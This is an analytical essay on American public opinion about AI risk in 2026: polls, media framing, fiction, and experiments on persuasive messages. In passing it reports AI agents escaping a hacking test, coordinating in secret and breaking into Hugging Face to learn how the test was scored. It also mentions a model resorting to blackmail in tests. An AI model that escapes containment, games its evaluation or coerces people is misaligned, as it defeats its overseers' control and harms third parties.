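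It's also unclear how many votes the issue changed. CBS News concludes that opposition to data centres helped the Democrats, because most people who opposed them voted Democratic. Many of those voters would have done so anyway, in a year when the president was unpopular. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. So an issue can be a "major factor" for someone without changing how they vote.

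This explanation accounts fairly well for how AI came up in the 2026 campaign. It explains much less about the quarter of voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher, because people who object to a data center's noise and electricity use aren't expressing a fear of extinction.

### The belief in extinction is shallow

Many of the 27% may have formed their answer on the spot, as people often seem to do when pollsters ask about extinction. If so, people who call extinction likely would probably be barely more inclined than others to make AI a priority.

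The Argument's figures allow a rough check. If 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI in their top two, about 2% of voters do both. The remaining 4% who rank AI in their top two don't think extinction likely, and presumably care about jobs, schools or something else. That gives:

- among voters who think extinction likely, 2 ÷ 27, or about 7%, put AI in their top two
- among all other voters, 4 ÷ 73, or about 5%, do

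If believing that AI will probably end the human race were unrelated to ranking AI among the top two issues, we would expect 1.6% of voters (27% of 6%) to do both. The actual figure is about 2%, though because of rounding it could be anywhere from 1% to 3%. The share of believers who rank AI in their top two could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, nearly nine in ten believers consider two other issues more pressing.

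Shallow belief would produce this result. It fits with how strongly answers about extinction depend on question wording, and with Rethink Priorities' finding that few Americans worried a lot about AI in daily life.

But the other explanations can produce the same result. Someone with a firm belief might avoid thinking about it because it is unbearable, or might expect extinction in three hundred years. Jain mentions no deadline for the prediction, and someone who expects it to come true in the distant future has no particular reason to raise it in a midterm election.

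Shallow belief still seems the best single explanation for the quarter who expect extinction, mainly because the other three require these people to have a settled expectation of doom that they almost never mention when they talk about politics. Distance probably contributes too, but it is hard to separate from shallow belief, since people have little reason to think hard about a danger they never meet. For the much larger group who are uneasy about AI without expecting extinction, there may be nothing to explain, because their worry is moderate and in 2026 they were also dealing with expensive petrol and a war.

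### Whether it is inconsistent to expect extinction and vote on prices

Some of the quarter presumably do mean it, and they may be being inconsistent. One could argue that anyone who cares about cheap groceries should care more about extinction, because extinction would end those too.

Suppose a voter puts the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at 50%. One candidate would lower it to 49%, and the other would save the voter's household $1,000 a year. Almost nobody would accept $1,000 a year for an extra one-in-a-hundred chance that their whole family will be killed, yet a vote for the second candidate looks like that trade. This is true even if the voter has no concern for future generations. The small chance that one vote decides the election doesn't change the comparison, because it reduces the expected benefit of voting for either candidate by the same proportion.

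The reply is that votes follow what candidates offer and can affect. An issue's pull on a vote is roughly:

pull = how much the outcome matters × how much the candidates differ in their effect on it

If both candidates would leave the risk of extinction at 50%, a voter has no reason to choose between them on that issue, however terrible extinction would be. The voter can then sensibly choose the candidate with the better plan for prices.

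Many American voters were probably in something like this position. In July, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Some of them may not have known the parties' policies, but the effect on their vote would be the same. Candidates also had little reason to take a stance on AI. When Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff in April which three issues would matter most to voters in November, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centres.

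Someone might object that the reply defends how people voted but not how they ranked the issues. Pew asked which issue people would most like to hear candidates talk about. A voter who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and who sees that neither party has a convincing policy on it, has an excellent reason to answer "AI", but only 2% did. A vote based on prices can be consistent with expecting extinction, but complete indifference to whether candidates mention AI is much harder to reconcile with that belief, unless the voter expects extinction to be very far off.

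Candidates and voters may also be waiting for each other. Campaign staff who think voters don't care about AI will advise candidates to talk about petrol, and voters who hear only about petrol can't choose between candidates on AI. If two otherwise similar candidates took clearly different positions on the danger, polling their voters would test what the quarter believe better than asking again how likely extinction is.

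## How news, fiction and incidents shape perceptions

Few people have seen an AI system do anything dangerous. Most of what people know about the danger comes from news reports, films and other people, so their worry may depend on what journalists and film-makers choose to show them. Two events in 2026 offered an unusual chance to check whether it does. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and in September leaders of the biggest AI companies called for a slowdown.

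### Three ways that media can change opinion

Agenda-setting is the effect of news coverage on which issues people think about. In the classic study, conducted during the 1968 American presidential election, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the issues that the voters' news sources had emphasized. The two rankings matched almost perfectly. That doesn't prove that coverage set the voters' priorities, because editors also cover what they think readers care about.

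Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Some were probably exaggerating, since people also claim to know about politicians who don't exist, but the story must still have reached many people. It didn't make AI a top priority for them, though. AI was still far behind the economy when AP-NORC asked about election issues in October.

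Framing affects how people think about an issue that already has their attention. A journalist can describe a slowdown in AI development as time for regulators to catch up, or as a gift to China. The Associated Press's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes both descriptions, the first from company leaders and the second from President Trump. Both could be accurate, but readers who see only one will weigh different considerations from readers who see only the other.

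Journalists frame polls too. Within five days in September, CBS News announced that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it, Landymore called the majority "terrified", and Reuters had anxiety at a new high. Landymore's article also came with a summary saying that most Americans were "buying" the warnings of AI leaders, a verb that makes them sound gullible. The polls behind these headlines differed, but not by nearly as much as the headlines did. (Whether a frame changes a reader's mind is a matter for controlled experiments.)

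Availability is the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that Americans thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, although disease killed roughly 15 times as many. Newspapers report fatal crashes but seldom report deaths from diabetes, so crashes come to mind more easily.

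Both British and American research participants brought up scams that use AI to copy a child's voice. A parent who has heard one such story can picture the phone call, and may then think the scam is more common than it is.

Extinction is different, because nobody can remember a case of it. Yet among people who told Pew that AI's risks were high, more gave loss of control as their main reason than gave misuse, such as scams. Real events alone are unlikely to bring loss of control to mind so often, and fiction is an obvious candidate for where people got the idea.

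### What science fiction makes easy to imagine

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, published an analysis of about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction in 2019. They found four recurring hopes, each with a fear attached:

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| AI lets people live far longer | They stop being human |
| AI frees people from work | Nobody needs them any more |
| AI satisfies people's desires | They lose interest in each other |
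| AI gives people power over their enemies | It turns on its makers |

In each pair, the fear is what happens if the hope comes true too completely. This may be one reason people find it easy to be both hopeful and worried about AI.

Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then surveyed a representative sample of British adults about these eight stories. Only two of the stories, longer life and an easier life, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots. The survey can't show that people got their concerns from films, because someone who has never watched science fiction could also dislike the idea of being replaced.

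A 2018 report from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, argued that popular stories about AI focus on machines with bodies and tend toward utopia or catastrophe. This is partly because a film needs something to show and a plot needs an enemy with a motive. Such stories make it easy to imagine a machine that hates people, but they are much less help in imagining a program that unfairly rejects loan applications, or a society that slowly hands over its decisions to software because the software is usually right.

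When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, about AI, he brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which robots set out to kill humanity, and said that people relate to it. But his main worry was his job, and his most detailed picture of the future was of driverless trucks running up and down the interstate at all hours, loading and unloading. One driver doesn't represent the public, but his answer shows that a person can use a film to describe danger while worrying mostly about something else.

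Polls also give little support to the idea that films dominate how people think about AI. Quinnipiac found more concern about humans misusing AI than about AI agents acting alone, which would be unlikely if people were thinking mainly of killer robots. Fiction probably helps people imagine an AI catastrophe without persuading most of them to expect one.

### What news outlets cover

Content analyses, in which researchers sort a large sample of articles by subject or tone, mostly find that the news is not full of stories about extinction. The amount of coverage therefore may not explain why so many people say they are concerned about it.

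In early 2025, Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos published an analysis of the AI harms that news outlets in 27 countries reported. They sorted the harms into six groups. Societal risks received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content, and effects on how people think. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones. The ranking partly depends on how the researchers defined the groups, since a broad group such as societal risks will collect more articles than a narrow one. Still, outlets gave much more attention to harms within society than to existential risks.

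An older study by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz examined 30 years of *The New York Times*, up to 2016, and found that its discussion of AI had been consistently more optimistic than pessimistic. Worries about loss of control and about jobs had grown toward the end of the period.

Journalists also rely heavily on the companies they write about. A study for the Reuters Institute at Oxford by J. Scott Brennen and colleagues analysed 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were tied to an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the people quoted or cited came from industry, almost twice as many as came from universities. In 2018 this mostly meant reporting what companies had to sell. If journalists still relied on companies this heavily in 2026, coverage would have become more alarming simply because people inside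 the companies were saying more alarming things.

All three studies predate the events of 2026, so they don't measure how much of that year's coverage was about catastrophe. They also count articles, which is an imperfect guide to influence because a reader may forget ten reports about chatbots in schools and remember one about human extinction.

### The break-in and the calls for a slowdown

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, when they escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Reuters, neither company knew at first. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack,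 apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

This was a real loss of control, but it didn't resemble an uprising in a film. The agents had no bodies and apparently weren't trying to harm anyone. A person whose idea of dangerous AI comes from *The Terminator* might consider the incident a computer crime.

The September warnings were easier to understand because they were in plain language. Leaders of companies building the most advanced systems called for slower development so that regulation could catch up. A researcher left Anthropic, one of those companies, over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%.

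### Opinion before and after

To see whether these events changed opinion, we have to compare answers to the same question. In a YouGov poll that ended on 2 April, 46% of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 39% said its impact was negative. YouGov asked what AI's effects will be, while Reuters/Ipsos asked what they are now, so the lower figure doesn't show that the break-in and the warnings made people calmer.

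Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, points out that comparable data on AI opinion over many years is rare and that most surveys are snapshots. A few questions asked in 2026 had also been asked earlier. Quinnipiac University Poll repeated its question about harm and good in daily life, and Reuters/Ipsos has asked about AI's impact on society since March. The Economist/YouGov asked about the pace of AI and trust in its ethical decisions just before June, and YouGov (2026) reports the answers from late July. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares recent answers about catastrophe with those from 2023.

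| Answer | Poll | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | Quinnipiac | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | −2 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | +3 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | Economist/YouGov | 65% (May–June 2026) | 63% (July 2026) | −2 |
| I don't trust AI to make ethical decisions | Economist/YouGov | 75% (May–June 2026) | 73% (July 2026) | −2 |
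| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | YouGov | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) | +19 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | YouGov | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) | −1 |

Everyday concern hardly moved. The margin of error in Quinnipiac's March poll was 3.3 points, so if September's was similar, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points (3.3 × √2). The true change could range from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3. A large rise is therefore unlikely, but the polls could have missed a small one.

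The "new high" in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is no stronger as evidence of a change. The August and September readings each have a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin on the change between them is about 4.2 points, more than the 3-point rise. If the pollsters asked every month from March to September and opinion never changed, September would still have had about a one-in-seven chance of being the highest reading. The two polls are both compatible with a rise of a point or two in negative views, although they seem to conflict on whether there was a rise.

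The July figures are only limited evidence of how the break-in affected public opinion, because many people may not have heard of it when the poll ran from 25 to 27 July.

Fear of catastrophe appears to have changed more, at least among liberals. The 19-point rise is far too large to be sampling error, but it took place over three years, and the two readings don't show how much of it came after July 2026. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for its question about human survival, so its 73% can't show whether opinion changed.

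YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Weighting these figures by the party balance YouGov uses for its samples gives roughly 42% of all Americans. The rapid rise in concern described in the headline fits with YouGov's British report, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which appeared after a week of warnings about AI.

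There is some sign that people came to see AI's risks as more serious while their expectations for daily life stayed the same. That would make sense, because a warning about extinction gives people no reason to think worse of a chatbot that helps with their emails. But the seriousness question doesn't specify catastrophe, so someone could call the risks very serious while thinking of jobs. The repeated questions are also too few and too far apart to establish the pattern.

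### Why the comparison can't isolate one event

Even if the result on Quinnipiac's everyday question had jumped by ten points in September, it would be hard to say that the warnings caused the jump, because so much else happened after March. Companies built more data centres, candidates campaigned on them, and AI systems became more capable. Nearly every American lived through these changes, so there is no comparison group that heard about the new data centres but not the warnings.

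Concern was also rising before any of it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, figures from Quinnipiac University Poll changed as follows:

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| Concerned that AI may make my own job obsolete (employed adults) | 21% | 30% |

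On the first question, the share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, so the rise came at least as much from people forming a view as from optimists changing theirs. Months of ordinary coverage could lead people to form a view without any single dramatic story. Personal experience could too, since the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51% over the same period.

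The earlier trend matters because an event's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the share expecting harm in daily life had kept rising by a point a month, it would have reached about 61% by September, but it was 53%. That would mean the break-in and the warnings reduced concern by 8 points, which hardly anyone would believe. If opinion had already levelled off, the break-in and the warnings had no visible effect. We can't tell from the polls which assumption is right.

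Concern about AI can also fall. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, has asked whether AI does more harm than good. The share saying more harm was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026, so the sharp rise in the last year only returned it to about its 2023 level. The 2023 figure came after the arrival of ChatGPT, when concern in Pew's series also jumped.

As with chatbot use, a real effect could be too small for polls to detect. If following the September news made people 4 percentage points more likely to call AI's impact negative, and 69% of people followed it, the national figure would rise by 2.8 points, which is within the margin of error for the change in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't wouldn't show whether the news had an effect either, because those who follow AI news may have been more worried to begin with.

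Liberals became much more concerned about AI ending humanity while conservatives didn't, although both have had three years of news about AI. This suggests that coverage doesn't simply frighten whoever sees it. The two groups may follow different outlets, or interpret the same stories differently depending on who is in power. Trump's opposition to a slowdown could have encouraged Republicans to discount the warnings and Democrats to accept them, but the gap may have opened before he expressed it.

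Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too fast. In July, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll published in October, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said it was developing too fast. The gap was about twice as large in the AP-NORC poll, but this may reflect the polls' different wording and apparently different answer options rather than a change after the warnings. YouGov's respondents could say they didn't know, while the three answers in the AP-NORC poll account for nearly everyone.

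### Whether the coverage inflates fear

Critics of the coverage can point to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Journalists report the test in which AI agents escape but not the thousands in which they don't, so readers can't judge how often escapes happen. Some headlines also overstate the evidence, for example by describing a risk rating as terror or a change within the margin of error as a record. Publications that depend on attention have a reason to prefer frightening stories.

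In defence of the coverage, journalists didn't invent the warnings. Hubinger works on AI at Anthropic, and the calls for a slowdown came from companies with a great deal to lose from one. The break-in happened, and two companies failed to notice it at first. The Associated Press describes the risk of AI evading human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern. A newspaper would be failing at its job if it left this out to keep readers calm.

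Both sides have a point, partly because they are talking about different things. A journalist can quote Hubinger accurately and still mislead readers about how common his view is. Few of the AI researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed in 2024 thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so reporters who rely on people inside a few companies may make the profession seem more worried than a survey would find. But that survey came two years before the break-in, and people inside the companies see systems that most academics don't.

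To show that coverage inflates fear, you need to know roughly how much fear is warranted, and experts disagree widely about that. Exaggeration about public opinion is easier to prove because you can compare the coverage with the poll. The claim that news of catastrophe created the public's unease is weaker. Existential risk was a minor theme in the coverage that Allaham and colleagues studied, and most of the recent rise in everyday concern came before the break-in and the September warnings.

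## Which messages about AI risk change minds

Several teams have run experiments that isolate the effect of a message about AI, which polls couldn't do for the September warnings. They show the message to some people, chosen at random, and not to others, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the message.

Studies of messages about AI risk differ in what they measure. A message can change what people believe (AI could cause human extinction), what they want done (politicians should step in) or what they do themselves (sign a petition, phone a member of Congress). Campaigners often assume that a message that changes one of these changes all three.

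### From wanting a policy to signing a petition

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would eliminate jobs and worsen working conditions, along with a promise to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none.

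Among people who read nothing, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. Reading the pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who gave job losses as an argument by 12.1 points, mostly among people who had been optimistic about AI's effect on work.

However, the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on whether people chose to support a petition. Respondents could support one of three petitions on Change.org, or none, and about 45% of those who had read no statement chose one. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5.

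Almost 43% of the sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did, or roughly one in fourteen of those who said they would. Some of this gap comes from the survey's design. The polling company didn't allow a link to the petition next to the question, so people had to wait until the final screen, and some had presumably lost interest by then. The researchers also couldn't tell which statement each signer had read, so the pessimistic statement may have produced a few more signatures undetected. Still, any study that measures only intentions probably overstates how many people a message will lead to act.

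### Whether warnings about extinction distract from present harms

The statements in that experiment were about work. Warnings about extinction have drawn a different objection, that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses catastrophic risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. Critics who argue this think attention is limited, so people who worry about a future superintelligence will worry less about biased software and fake pornography. Some add that the distraction suits technology companies.

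If the critics are right, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms as less serious. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Through Prolific, they recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines differed in content but not in tone.

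The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. Each question appeared in one of the earlier experiments and again in June.

| What people rated | First experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
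| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Only one of the six figures for present harms is negative, the direction the distraction claim predicts, and that result didn't reappear in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so about three would look statistically significant by chance if no headline had any effect (69 × 0.05). After they corrected for this, the negative result narrowly missed significance. The 0.18 rise in February remained significant, but the smaller rise in June did not.

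That rise suggests that one worry about AI may even increase others, as the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. This is plausible, since someone who reads that AI could escape human control has a new reason to distrust it with loan applications. The evidence is weak, but stronger than the evidence that one worry distracts from another.

The experiments don't settle every version of the claim, because people rated each harm separately and didn't have to weigh one against another, as they would in a ranking. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings and answers about petitions and AI policy, but the results in the article itself are ratings of beliefs.

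The claim is also often about officials. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Britain's parliament, warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. Ministers have limited time for AI and do have to choose how to use it, and an experiment on the public can't show what they choose.

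Hoes and Gilardi also found that people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes the respondents as "much more worried" about present risks. This goes a little further than the data, because respondents were asked about capability, likelihood and impact, not worry. They thought existential harms would have about the same impact as present ones if they happened. These answers may be quick reactions, like the German ratings of AI developments.

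### Whether it matters that AI sounds human

Some critics say phrases such as "the model thinks" make AI seem more capable than it is, and they object to these more than to warnings about AI. Warm metaphors for AI are linked to trust in it, but that link can't show whether wording changes opinions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly.

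Between January and May 2026, 815 Americans without a computing background answered questions, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answered questions again. (They were the 815 out of 900 who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.) Four groups read neutral explanations of either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. For each topic, one group's text described AI in human terms and the other's did not. For example, the version in human terms said nobody knows how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said nobody knows the mechanisms behind them.

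The human-like wording made almost no difference. Averaged over both topics, readers of the human-like versions became 0.115 points more positive about AI's impact on society on a five-point scale, and readers of the plain versions 0.09 points, a difference of about 0.03. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of about eight in favor of no effect, meaning the data were about eight times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one. This is fairly good evidence that the wording had little or no immediate effect, though reading such phrases every day for years might still influence people.

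A fifth group of 97 people read about AI's dangers in an overview of catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of tests in which a model resorted to blackmail. The table compares this group's changes with the average change in the four neutral groups, calculated from Hou and colleagues' results.

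| Change after reading, on a five-point scale | Neutral texts | Text on dangers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society is positive | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Testing can make AI safe | +0.19 | −0.32 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.54 | −0.14 |

A fall of 0.40 is equivalent to two in five readers moving down one step, for example from "neutral" to "slightly negative", while the rest stay put. The warning lowered people's view of AI's impact by about half a step compared with the neutral groups. The Bayes factor for the change was over 147,000, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

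Reading about AI's dangers seems to have increased people's fear of losing control, although the last row shows a decrease. Agreement fell in every group because the later questions were harder to agree with. The earlier ones included whether people may rely on AI too much, and the later ones whether they may become unable to turn it off. Agreement fell least among people who had read the warning. The difference was 0.4 of a step compared with all four neutral groups, or 0.2 compared with the two that read about chatbots. Hou and colleagues looked only at the before-and-after change among people who read the warning, and called the result inconclusive.

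The drop in confidence in safety testing could be a problem for anyone who wants warnings to lead to regulation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a summary of an Oxford master's dissertation, reports a study of 1,200 Americans in which fear was a major driver of support for a pause in AI development. Support for regulation seemed to depend even more on the belief that regulation would work than on fear. A text that frightens people and convinces them that testing is useless might do little to build support for a law that requires testing. Hou and colleagues didn't ask their readers about any law, so nobody knows whether this happened to them.

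### A talk at Harvard

In each of these experiments, people were paid to take part and read alone. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people chose to come to Harvard University to hear Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that sufficiently advanced AI would probably cause human extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. One objection was that chatbots may understand human values better than other kinds of AI would, because they learn from human writing.

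Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched the answers of 89 people who took an anonymous survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median is the midpoint of the band containing the middle answer, so it couldn't rise from 50% without jumping to at least 70%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

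The people who knew least about the subject moved most:

| How much people had heard of the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The simplest explanation is that the newcomers hadn't heard the arguments before, while people who had read a great deal about extinction risk had already taken them into account, whether or not they accepted them. The groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates rose more.

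Other explanations are possible. Newcomers may have been less sure of their views and readier to defer to a confident speaker or to give the answer that seemed expected. Participants also reported their prior knowledge only after the talk, when those who had just learned a lot might have decided that they had known little before. The fall among experts is based on only two people, so it is very weak evidence.

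Self-selection is a larger problem. People who spend an evening at a talk with "everyone dies" in the title are probably more open to the idea than most. The audience's median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, although the researchers weren't told to assume that development would go on unimpeded. The study also had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. It shows that a talk can change the views of interested people who are new to the subject, but not how it would affect people who wouldn't have attended.

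Before the talk, 93% of respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so there was little room for an increase. The share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Kestin and Soares didn't ask whether respondents planned to do anything about the risk.

### Why extinction might fail to mobilize people

Warnings about extinction can change beliefs, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that they are no use to campaign organizers. The researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

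In the method, called maximum difference scaling, each person saw four random messages at a time and had to pick the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Over 15 rounds, a person saw each of the 18 messages about three times. A message scores well if people often pick it as the strongest and seldom as the weakest, and about zero if they pick it equally often as each.

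Messages about jobs ranked first on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and communications, and two of them are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last, but they recommend a strategy that the result supports. They explain the result with three psychological claims, and admit they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these claims applies to AI.

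Warnings that AI could kill everyone seem able to persuade people. Terror management theory implies that they should fail or backfire, because a reminder of death makes people anxious, so they cling to what they already believe and dismiss the message. But extinction headlines raised belief in catastrophic risk in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and none of the 15 relative newcomers at Harvard became less worried. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than messages about inequality, though they are surely a stronger reminder of death.

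Trippenbach and colleagues name *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success in raising public concern. They explain this by saying that nuclear war was less abstract than AI takeover, because people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That may be true, but it doesn't support this claim, because a film about nuclear war reminds viewers of death whether or not the war seems abstract to them.

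A weaker version of the claim could still be true. Avoiding thoughts of death may reduce how many people read a warning without making it less persuasive to those who do. Researchers pay participants to read to the end, and the Harvard audience had chosen to listen. Outside those settings, people can see the word "extinction" and scroll past.

Another claim is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose the length of task that an AI system can complete doubles every four months. After two years, it will have doubled six times, to 64 times the original length (2⁶). Someone who expects each four-month period to add only as much as the first would guess 7 times (1 + 6). To that person, a story in which AI goes from office assistant to superintelligence within a few years sounds like science fiction.

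Psychologists have measured the bias since the 1970s, but it is less clear that it explains why extinction came last. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that the bias affects even highly educated people who know about it, so it presumably also affects many of those who worry about extinction. It should also make people underestimate how quickly AI could take over office work, yet jobs were the strongest theme. And most Americans tell pollsters that AI is advancing too quickly. None of the experiments measured the bias, so its role in opinion about AI is unknown.

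The remaining claim is that people remember information better when they can connect it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This explanation fits the ranking best, since most people have had a job and know a child. Trippenbach and colleagues add that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. They concede that search data is a limited measure of public concern.

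To be persuasive, a message may only need to describe something people can picture happening to somebody, even if it couldn't happen to them. People aged 65 and over, most of whom have retired and have no young children, responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children. People without children ranked messages about children second. Battiston and colleagues similarly found that their statements raised demand for government action without making people think their own jobs were in more danger.

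If that is right, events can change the ranking. The messages went out nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, when there was no comparable case to point to. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups held just after the break-in, in which liberal and conservative men and women used a dial to record their reactions to messages. The story that worked with all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, went on to the break-in, and only then turned to catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure an effect, but these suggest that a campaign can include catastrophe if it doesn't begin with it.

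### How a message can persuade people and still come last

Extinction warnings changed minds in some studies and ranked last in another, but these results can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi compared a warning with no message, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared one with 17 other messages. A warning could rank last and still make people more willing to act than no message would.

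The studies also measured different outcomes. In an invented example, 100 people read about extinction and 100 others read about jobs. The extinction text convinces 20 people that AI is more dangerous than they thought, but only one of them writes to a politician, because the rest can't see what a letter would achieve. Most readers of the jobs text already believe what it says, so it convinces only five, but three people write. The extinction text would do better in an experiment that measured beliefs, even though the jobs text would be more useful to a campaign. In a real experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a pessimistic statement raised demand for government action but did not change willingness to sign a petition.

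That case also raises doubts about Trippenbach and colleagues' findings, because the statement was about jobs. Their respondents only predicted which messages would make them act, and people are bad at such predictions, as the petition showed. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. So jobs may be the theme people find most compelling but not the one that gets them to act. We still need an experiment that randomly assigns people to messages about extinction, jobs or children, then counts the actual letters or signatures from each group.

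Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize people over everyday harms partly because they hope the resulting laws will also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A law passed after a chatbot contributes to a suicide could require independent audits, which might also catch more dangerous systems. They accept that the law could just as easily do no more than set an age limit for chatbots. If the campaign never mentioned catastrophe, its supporters would have little reason to ask for more than that.

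### How long the effects last

Of the main experiments, only the one by Battiston and colleagues included a follow-up survey, which 2,991 of the original respondents answered about two months after the first. By then, the groups no longer differed in how much they wanted politicians to intervene.

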